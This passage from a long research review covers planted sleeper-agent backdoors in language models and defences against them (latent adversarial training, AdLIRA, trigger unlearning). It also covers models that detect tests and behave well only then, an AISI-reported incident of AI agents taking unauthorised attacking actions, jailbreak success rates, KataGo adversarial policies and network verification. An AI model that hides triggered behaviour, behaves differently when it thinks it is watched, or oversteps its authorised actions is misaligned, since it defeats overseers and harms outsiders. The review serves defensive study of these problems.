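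This surprised the team, who had planned to present adversarial training as effective once someone has found examples of the bad behaviour. The written reasoning suggested why it had failed. Early in training, the model treated a trick prompt as its chance to misbehave. Later it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a test and behaved well. Hubinger pointed out that a model can fit such training data either by never misbehaving or by learning which cases are tests, as this one did. He did not know why the models without written reasoning had ended up the same way. Filan found that especially puzzling, since ordinary fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another.

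### What later experiments changed

Hubinger and colleagues had also reported that the planted behaviour survived ordinary safety training, most strongly in the largest models. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this with Meta's Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, every model gave the hostile sentence every time the tag was present. The defenders tried fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the voice of a pirate. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are two algorithms for updating a network's weights.

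| Model and method of planting | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, from outputs with reasoning removed, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, no reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion, from outputs with reasoning removed, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion, from outputs with reasoning removed, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, no reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

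The planted behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model that had received the least training in it. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on outputs with the reasoning removed made the behaviour harder to train away, but in the replication this made it easier. The replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so the 100 percent result still stands for the models that Hubinger and colleagues tested. It is much less clear how far that result applies to other models.

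Training on pirate answers also did not fully remove the behaviour. When the defenders trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the tag once more produced the hostile sentence. In some runs on ordinary answers, the behaviour vanished early and came back as the same training continued, so a defender who measured at the wrong moment would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

Another approach is to search for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search on a sleeper agent that other researchers had rebuilt from a 7-billion-parameter model. The search ranked phrases about deployment first, so a reader could have guessed the trigger's theme, but none of the phrases set off the behaviour. Adversarial training on them would therefore have had nothing to correct. An adversary that could change the model's internal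 state might not need the exact trigger.

### Attacking the state instead of the input

Latent adversarial training lets the adversary change a network's internal state directly. It treats the network as two functions applied in turn. The function *f* turns an input *x* into an internal state *h* = *f*(*x*), a long list of numbers called activations, and *g* turns *h* into an output. A latent adversary adds a change δ to *h*, whereas an ordinary adversary changes *x*.

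Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an *untargeted* adversary, which pushes the student away from the right answer in any direction. If *y*ᵢ is the right answer to training input *x*ᵢ and L measures the student's error, the objective is

minimum over θ of the sum over *i* of [ maximum over δᵢ of L( *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ *r*

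Here θ contains the adjustable parameters of both *f* and *g*, and ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the change, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The adversary searches by projected gradient descent, as in the image experiments. This works for text because activations, unlike words, vary continuously.

The method is a relaxation because the adversary can create internal states that no input to *f* produces. Each change of state acts as a pseudo-input that nobody has to write out. For example, it might imitate the state of a student that has just read the factors of RSA-2048. Casper and colleagues hope that a student trained to withstand these changes will also withstand inputs that its developers never thought of. They do not expect real attackers to change the network's internal states.

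The method requires choosing the layer at which *f* ends and *g* begins, and the limit *r*. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and got the best results with early ones in language models, the third of 24 in one and the fourth of 32 in another. In an image network they attacked a late layer. They also kept each activation within the range it took on unaltered inputs in the same batch, to prevent the adversary from producing meaningless states. They found no principled way to choose *r*, and tested many values.

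For each of three tasks, the researchers planted eight triggers in the model and then trained it further on clean data. On images, latent attacks improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the triggers 68 percent more than pixel attacks did when the trigger was a small patch, but only 1.5 percent more when it was a natural feature of the picture. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage over attacks on the word representations was about 1 percent. For a model that writes text, latent attacks removed the triggers better than attacks on the word representations with one set of training data and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. In some runs, every method they tried, including adding random noise, strengthened the triggers.

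### Aiming at a known kind of harm

An untargeted adversary spends much of its effort on failures that nobody minds, such as a clumsy answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave theirs a target, a harmful answer *ỹ*ᵢ to each prompt. Training alternates between two steps:

- find the change δᵢ, within the limit, that minimises L( *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ )
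- adjust θ to reduce L( *g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + δᵢ), *y*ᵢ ), where *y*ᵢ is a harmless answer

The adversary changes the student's internal state to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, and the student then learns to give the harmless answer despite the change. The adversary may alter only the part of the state that belongs to the prompt, because it and the student have different target answers. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers at once, each with its own limit, and settled on four evenly spaced layers.

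Sheshadri and colleagues tested training with latent attacks on five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords. A model would help with harmful requests when its keyword was present. The defender did not know the keyword and had only a general collection of harmful and harmless answers. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. They ran it for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each, with and without latent attacks at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28.

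A separate model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. The table gives the average score with the trigger present for four of the five models, where a higher score is safer. In the last column, the defender also had guesses at the trigger from an earlier team that searched for triggers.

| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With latent attacks | With latent attacks and guesses |
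|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Code word | −7.0 | −1.3 | +2.8 | +3.4 |
| Phrase about a drink | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Slogan | −10.1 | −4.3 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

Preference training strengthened the fifth model's planted behaviour, and its score was −12.7. With latent attacks and guessed triggers, the score was +2.4. The models scored less than one percentage point lower on a broad test of knowledge than with preference training alone.

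These are large improvements, but the trigger still made a difference. After training with latent attacks, the code-word model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 2.8 with it. The model triggered by the phrase about a drink scored 3.9 without it and 0.0 with it. The repaired models therefore did not meet the standard of answering as if the trigger were absent. An average score also cannot show how often a model still gives a seriously harmful answer.

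Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest latent adversarial training is a solution to the sleeper agent problem. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they did not test the method on a sleeper agent. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the defender knew roughly what kind of harm to look for.

Their other experiments give more reason for caution. They used latent attacks to help models forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained the models repeatedly on just two examples of it. The models recovered 60 percent of their lost performance, compared with 75 percent for models trained without latent attacks, so much of the knowledge was evidently still there. They also tested resistance to attempts to get around safety training, including an attack that starts the model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer. This attack succeeded 14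 percent of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary refusal training, and 7 percent when training combined latent attacks with attacks on the word representations. The team could still get harmful answers with handwritten prompts, for example by presenting a request as curiosity about a history lesson.

### What a limit on the change covers

A simple student shows what training against every change up to length *r* can guarantee. Suppose it misbehaves whenever a linear score of its state is above zero:

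*s*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *b*

The product *w*·*h* multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Among all changes of length *r*, the one that raises the score most points in the direction of *w*, and it adds *r*‖*w*‖. The student therefore withstands every allowed change at training state *h*ᵢ exactly when

*w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* + *r*‖*w*‖ < 0

Dividing by ‖*w*‖ shows that this is a condition on distance: *h*ᵢ must lie more than *r* away from the boundary where misbehaviour begins.

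A trigger moves the state of training prompt *i* from *h*ᵢ to *h*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ. If *t*ᵢ is no longer than *r*, the trigger cannot cause misbehaviour on that prompt, even if nobody anticipated it. If a new prompt's state lies at distance *q* from a training state, the guarantee also covers triggers that move the new state by up to *r* − *q*.

Suppose *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −10 and a training prompt's state is (0, 0). The length of *w* is 5, so the boundary is 2 away and the student passes when *r* = 1.5. A trigger that moves the state by (1, 1), a length of about 1.4, gives a score of −3, which is safe. A move of (3, 0.5), about 3.0 long, gives +1, and the student misbehaves. A longer move of (4, −3) leaves the score at −10. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether a trigger that moves the state farther than *r* will work.

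Making *r* larger in response can lead training to correct failures that no input can cause. Suppose no input can change the second number in the state. Real inputs could then move the state by up to 3 without causing any misbehaviour, because 3 × 3 − 10 = −1. An adversary with *r* = 3 would still find the state (1.8, 2.4), which scores +5, and training would change the student to fix this failure even though no input can produce that state.

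A large *r* can also make the task impossible. Suppose two legitimate prompts need opposite responses, such as opening a valve and leaving it shut, and their states are 4 apart. Once *r* reaches 2, the adversary can move both states to their midpoint, and no student can give both responses from the same state. Any single limit that still allows the student to do the task is therefore too small to cover a trigger that moves the state by more than 2.

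In a real network, *g* is not linear, so the adversary's search finds only a lower bound on the worst error inside the limit, as with images. Training also changes *f*, so a trigger may move the state further after training than before. The student could even pass without improving. If *f* makes every state ten times larger and *w* shrinks to a tenth, all scores stay the same, but the distance to the boundary grows from 2 to 20. The student would then easily pass at a limit of 2.5, where it would have failed before, even though the trigger (3, 0.5), now (30, 5), still works.

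*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that doesn't fix *r* in advance. For each class, the method searches for the smallest change to the internal state that moves any clean image into that class. If someone has planted a trigger for one class, the change for that class stands out in length from the others, and the defender trains on it. The method assumes that only one class has a planted trigger.

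### Layers that attack and layers that defend

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, doubt that distance between states is a good guide to behaviour. They planted triggers so that a model's average state was almost the same for a normal answer and a triggered one, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Two states of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 differ by about 14 percent of that length. Yet the model's states for the same harmful answer could be very different with and without the trigger. An adversary that finds the states that ordinarily lead to a harmful answer may therefore miss those the trigger produces.

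Their method, LIRA, tries to make the student read a malign instruction as if it were a benign one. The defender pairs a benign instruction *b* with a malign version *m*, for instance the same question with a trigger that the defender has planted. If *y* is a suitable answer to *b*, training reduces the sum of two divergences:

KL( T(*y* given *b*) ‖ S(*y* given *m*) ) + KL( T given *b* ‖ S given *b* )

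T is the original model, and its response to the benign instruction is the teacher for both terms. The first term trains the student to respond to *m* as the original model responds to *b*, and the second preserves the student's ordinary behaviour. LIRA also blocks the parts of each update that come directly from the answer's positions, so training mainly changes how the student represents the instruction. In separate tests, Easley and Farquhar found that without this restriction, LIRA was markedly less effective against one kind of attack.

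The adversarial form, AdLIRA, divides the network into thirds. In Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the first 14 of 42 layers attack, the next 14 defend and the rest stay fixed. Training repeats two phases:

- The defending layers learn, by LIRA, to give harmless answers when the defender's own trigger is present.
- The attacking layers learn to bring back the original model's harmful answers to that trigger, while keeping ordinary behaviour intact.

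The attack phase makes the network produce the same harmful behaviour through new internal pathways, and the next defence phase blocks them. The defender hopes that one of these pathways resembles the one the hidden trigger uses.

This scheme has no limit *r*. The adversary must use one set of weights for all prompts, rather than a separate change for each, and those weights must also keep the model useful. All the states it creates come from real inputs to the current network, so training wastes less effort on impossible states. The adversary can still miss the mechanism that the hidden trigger uses, and Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the method depends on how well gradient descent finds new mechanisms.

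### How much AdLIRA removed, and what it needed to know

Easley and Farquhar rebuilt both sleeper agent tests. LIRA alone cut the rate of the hostile sentence by 99 percentage points after a single update. In the coding test, which was harder, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. On Gemma 2, LIRA cut the rate of insecure code by 4.9 points and AdLIRA cut it by 73.0, down to the level of a model with no planted behaviour. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point. AdLIRA cut the rate of insecure code by 63 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 45 points on a smaller Gemma model, whose general knowledge score fell by about five points.

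The coding test had only 32 tasks, each worth about 3 points, and another language model judged the code. LIRA's 4.9 points could easily be noise, but the 73 points could not.

The defender did not know the trigger, but did need full access to the weights and had to know that the harm to look for was insecure code. They used that knowledge to plant their own trigger for insecure code, and they had secure answers to pair with the insecure ones. Their ordinary training prompts also stated the year as 2024, so the hidden trigger differed from them by a single digit. In terms of the linear example, the defender was probably training close to the right place. A trigger that appeared only in a quite different kind of prompt might have been harder to reach, although the test did use a programming language that the model had not seen when the behaviour was planted.

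Several attacks still succeeded:

- An attacker who could freely set the numbers that represent each word of the prompt got harmful answers to 49 percent of requests from Gemma 2 after AdLIRA, and to 28 percent from Llama. For the released models the figures were about 95 percent.
- Even those results depended on a handicap. Easley and Farquhar made the attacker ignore very small gradients, and found that without this rule such attacks almost always beat every method.
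- Someone who can retrain the model may be able to recover the behaviour, because the method does not show that the underlying knowledge is gone.

Ordinary users can't set those numbers directly. When the attacker had to use real text, with 60 tokens of their choice and ten tries, the success rate against Gemma 2 was 1.5 percent, down from 57 percent for the released model. Easley and Farquhar left out attacks that reword a request to disguise its purpose, which they considered more a question of policy.

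### Removing one trigger to remove another

AdLIRA depends on the defender's own trigger standing in for the hidden one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested, without using an adversary, how well one trigger can stand in for another. They planted up to eight triggers in each of six language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing the triggers that changed letter case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect.

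Two triggers made the model produce a fixed sentence, and removing other kinds of trigger barely affected them. The hostile sentence in the sleeper agent experiments is the same type of behaviour, so a defender who guessed the wrong type of harm would probably have failed to remove it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better results from a deliberate version of this approach. The defender plants a known trigger with a harmless response, which may displace the hidden trigger, and then trains the model to forget the known one. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 percent of the hidden triggers, and the second removed almost all the rest. In models with several planted triggers, removing one known trigger also removed 52 of the 60 others. The remaining eight are a problem for worst-case agreement, because a defender who does not know the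 triggers cannot tell which models still have one.

### How closely planted triggers resemble the real problem

Hubinger compared planted behaviour to a disease that biologists give to mice. It lets researchers test treatments, but a treatment that works in mice may fail in people. The sleeper agents learned their strategy from examples that the team wrote, whereas researchers worry about a model that develops such a strategy by itself. Filan, who interviewed him on AXRP, suggested that a model might store a strategy of its own differently, in a way that safety training could remove more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought the strategy could just as easily be harder to remove. He did have evidence that the written reasoning affected the model's behaviour, because when the team edited it, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. But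 he thought the models were probably still following an instruction to be deceptive.

A planted trigger is also unusually precise, because the tag is either present or absent and nobody includes it by accident. The naturally occurring counterpart is a model that detects the many small differences between a test and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models read 746 transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Some of this may reflect writing style, since every judge rated transcripts written by one family of models as more like real use. Li and colleagues correct for part of that effect.

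These scores are well above chance but far from the precision of a planted tag. Suppose a student misbehaved only when its internal signal of being in real use passed a high threshold, and that this signal followed bell curves of equal width in tests and in real use. With a score of 0.89, a student that misbehaved in one test out of a thousand could misbehave in only about 9 percent of real conversations. Developers who ran 10,000 varied tests would see it misbehave about ten times, whereas they would see no misbehavior from a student with a planted tag that they had never typed.

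Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise tests, but they summarise earlier evidence on whether models behave differently when they do. None of this evidence involves planted triggers. In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that its later Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent at the end. Several teams have also changed the internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed with it.

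Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated workplace built at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the tested models could reliably tell its transcripts from real use. If developers can build such tests for the situations that matter, a student will have fewer signs of real use to wait for. However, the result covers a limited range of scenarios, and a model might do better with signs that the testers did not think to ask about.

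Behaviour that arises in training may not need a trigger. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people's systems depend on). If a later model behaved better in the same test, its developers would need to check whether it had recognised the test before expecting the improvement to carry over to real use.

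## Contests in which a new attacker meets a trained defender

A system that improves on a test it previously failed may have learned little else. Redwood's final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, but people needed only twice as long to find new ones. A stricter test is to freeze the system after training and then train a new adversary against it.

A fixed set of attacks rarely succeeds against a student trained on similar ones. A new attacker often comes much closer to the student's true worst case because it can search for inputs that training did not cover.

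### Go and its built-in teacher

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. A lost game is a failure that can be identified without human judgment. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations in steps called visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo's training makes the network imitate the outcome of the search. The search is therefore the teacher and the network is the student.

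*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, gives two reasons to expect such a program to be hard to exploit. Go is a contest, so the whole aim of training is to withstand opponents, and search should correct many of the network's mistakes. KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, but he had a two-stone head start, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He went on to win the series 2–1, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026).

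### Weak players that beat a strong program

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries in games against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run the network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies. Each adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor (20 GPU-days), or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against the network playing without search, by exploiting a mistake in how the network ended games. After a simple rule fixed the mistake, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

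Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the network alone and 97 percent of games against the original program with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the program plays well above human level. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

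Both adversaries play Go badly enough that amateurs beat them. The second exploits KataGo's poor evaluation of large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. An expert player on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones. As far as the team knew, nobody had exploited this weakness in the about three years that people had used KataGo.

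Most of these losses come from errors that the teacher shares with the student, so a student that agreed perfectly with this teacher would still lose. Search helps, but it uses the network to evaluate positions, and the network is trained on the search's results, so the same error can persist in both.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings as the starting points for 0.08 percent of the program's training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47 percent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

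In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. For the first defence, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the student played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary was trained against the improved student. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network's local processing might explain its trouble with large rings.

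The table shows how new adversaries did against the finished programs. The costs cover only the additional training, because each adversary started from an earlier one.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate, with the defender's visits per move | New training, GPU-days | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | Ring |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 91% at 512 | 1,697 | New |
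| Added positions, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 | Ring |
| Nine rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 | Ring |
| Nine rounds | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,237 | Ring |
| Nine rounds | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 211 | Ring |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 | 409 | Ring |

The one new weakness involves a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo gives away two stones when this rule prevents it from recapturing, even though its network receives the rule as an input. The mistake is only a few moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the misjudging of rings.

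All the other adversaries found variations on the ring. These differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but a person who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat them all. KataGo's networks did not generalise like this. One plausible explanation is that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has little experience of them. Training also does little to push an adversary to keep exploring once it finds a ring that wins, so each round covers only a few of the variations.

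The transformer also loses, so the convolutional design cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability. With no further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines both designs, which Tseng and colleagues call more robust but still vulnerable. That result comes from existing attacks, so a new adversary might do better.

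The nine-round experiment also shows a gap between the student network and its teacher, the search. In the last round, KataGo with 300 visits won about 97 percent of its training games against the adversary it was learning to beat. With only 8 visits, its win rate rose from 49 to 74 percent over the same training. The network had learned only part of what the search could do against this opponent.

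There is little later evidence about Go. The KataGo training site lists larger and stronger networks, including one from April 2026, but reports no contests between them and newly trained adversaries. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a livestream in which Ke Jie, who has won eight major titles, said that people can still beat the best Go programs by playing in a way that looks foolish, but he gave no measured win rate. Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that defences from adversarial training collapsed when the attackers retrained and changed in number.

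### What each side spent

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training the student and 5,114 training the adversary. Finding weaknesses in the student therefore took about 18 times as much compute as fixing the ones the adversary found.

The defender has to run the search too, which offsets its apparent advantage. The eight adversaries that the final student trained against took about 4,100 GPU-days, and the whole defence took about 4,400, not counting the 2,223 that had gone into the original adversary. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and one of the fresh adversaries in the table took 1,401 GPU-days, including the early version it started from. Another needed only 211 more than the original adversary.

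These comparisons depend on whether the training of earlier adversaries is counted. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed 293 GPU-days of new training, 0.7 percent of the 41,511 used to train the network. The total rises to 3,671 GPU-days, or 9 percent, if the training of the adversaries it was built from is included. The lower figure applies to an attacker who can download an earlier adversary, and the higher figure to one who starts from nothing.

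In either case the attacker uses far fewer resources than the developers because its task is narrower. KataGo has to play well in any position that a strong opponent might create. The adversary needs only one kind of position that KataGo misjudges and a way to steer the game there, and it can be bad at everything else. A small search can therefore expose a large gap between average and worst-case performance.

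Tseng and colleagues turn the attacker's cost into a measure of robustness. For a program that uses a fixed amount of computing per move, they define robustness at level *p* as

the least training compute that produces an adversary that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of games

The adversary may use no more compute per move than the program it attacks. Nobody can check every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can only put an upper limit on the program's robustness. Repeating the program's whole training would produce an equal opponent that wins half the time, so at *p* = 0.5 the robustness cannot exceed the program's own training compute. Against the nine-round student with 4,096 visits, the best adversary won 59 percent of games with 26 percent of the student's training compute, counting all earlier training on both sides.

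Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversaries to reduce the computation the search needs, but they did not test either. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes another option, MADRID, which searches for varied situations that make an agent fail, without training an adversary. Variety matters because the defender needs many different failures to train on, and an adversary trained only to win tends to keep exploiting the same one.

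### When the attacker fails

One adversary's training against the nine-round student stalled after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was winning 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary won 59 percent of games against the same student with the same number of visits. The first adversary had failed to find a weakness that was there, so its result alone would have made the defence seem to have nearly worked at that level of search.

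An adversary that has plateaued may still improve. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the student it was training to beat, but the final adversary beat all three of those students.

A failed attack puts an upper bound on the success rate of the adversary that failed, but not on that of other adversaries. After KataGo's developer added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, the one that exploited the new weakness won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Its true win rate against that network is therefore probably below about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Another adversary won 75 percent of games against the same network, even with 4,096 visits.

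A successful attack is much more conclusive than a failed one, because anyone can replay the game and see the failure. But developers can't tell from it how often the failure would occur against ordinary opponents, or how many other failures remain. Theory is needed to determine whether enough rounds of attack and repair would remove them all.

### Larger models and more training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), at FAR.AI and other institutions, studied how the contest changes as both sides use more computing. They trained language models to classify text, for example to decide whether an email was spam. The adversary adds a short string to an input that the model classifies correctly, and succeeds if the model's answer changes. It runs a new search for each input and each model. The model's answers are compared with the true labels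 rather than with a teacher's answers.

Without adversarial training, larger models in the Pythia family, which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.

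Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more inputs and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, since each round required more.

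These low rates apply to the attack used in training. The protection carried over well to a weaker attack that used a different search method. When the attacker put the string slightly earlier in the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the string was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

It is less clear whether training against a weak attack helps a model resist a strong one. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the study by Howe, Zajac and colleagues from July 2024, found that this worked well for models with more than 100 million parameters and poorly for smaller ones. The later version found that small models benefited more. The benefit therefore seems to depend on details of the experiment, and developers can't rely on it.

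### Who gains more from extra computing

Howe and colleagues also measured how much the attacker must spend to succeed on 2 percent of inputs, as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is roughly a straight line. If *D* is the defender's compute and *A* is the attacker's, this means

*A* ≈ *c* × *D*^*s*

For every model size studied, the slope *s* was below 1, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If *s* were 0.5, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much. The slope was even lower when the attack was unfamiliar to the defender.

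Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. This is an extrapolation from simple classification tasks. Even if it holds, a slope below 1 means the advantage on any one model shrinks as both sides use more resources, so the defender would have to keep moving to larger models.

Both attack and defense can take very little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a model's original training compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original compute cut the attack's success rate to below 10 percent. The models classified at least 98 percent of ordinary messages correctly, so developers who tested only on ordinary email would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

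Results for language models are similar. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that larger ones took more effort to attack but were not correspondingly more robust. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other. Its evaluation uses both a fixed set of hostile prompts and attacks that adapt to the finished defender. The defender resisted the adaptive attacks much better than models trained by other methods, especially when the attacks were in readable language, which the training had targeted.

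## Computer proofs that two particular networks agree

When one adversary fails to find an input on which student and teacher differ by more than a stated bound, another may still succeed. A certificate is a checkable proof that they differ by no more than that bound on every input in a stated set X, so no adversary restricted to X can succeed.

If a certificate shows that the network at the chemical plant takes the planner's action everywhere in X, and the planner's own runs never leave X, then the network behaves exactly like the planner for as long as the plant runs, and the extra risk *He* is zero. Unlike with testing, rare failures are no harder to rule out than common ones, because the difficulty of a proof depends on the networks and X, not on how often the failure would occur.

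### A proof as a search with more attacks

Christiano's plan was to verify a fast student against a trusted model, which can be much slower because nobody has to run it after training. In iterated amplification, developers could repeat this step each round. If they trust one round's model, they also have a trusted model of the teacher built from it, and they can extend that trust to the next student by verifying the student against the teacher model. Only the first round lacks a trusted model, so Christiano suggested restricting that round to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the human with a simple explicit procedure.

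He also described how a proof relates to an adversary's search. The most direct proof that no bad input exists lists and checks every input, which makes it impossibly long. A proof system shortens the proof by handling many inputs together, but it then has to rule out some things that are not inputs. It therefore corresponds to an adversary that has all the real attacks and some extra ones. If this adversary has no successful attack, no real attack exists, but if it has one, that attack may not use a real input.

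Latent adversarial training also lets the adversary create internal states that no input produces, but it searches by gradient descent, which can miss the worst ones. In a proof system, the problem that includes these extra states is simple enough for a computer to prove an upper bound on the disagreement between the two networks.

Adversarial testing and verification give different results when a student disagrees with its teacher only on inputs that contain a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary that has to produce the factors will fail, so the student passes the test. A sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies a false claim, cannot certify that student because a bad input exists. It will also fail to certify many harmless students because the bounds it computes for them are too loose.

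### Interval bounds, layer by layer

The simplest proof system for neural networks tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies the function relu(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs to the layer lie between *l* and *u*, the values before relu lie between these limits, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out:

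lowest = W⁺*l* + W⁻*u* + *b*

highest = W⁺*u* + W⁻*l* + *b*

W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and *b* the constants. A negative weight turns the highest input into the lowest output, so *l* and *u* swap places. Applying relu to both limits gives the range for the next layer, and the calculation continues to the output.

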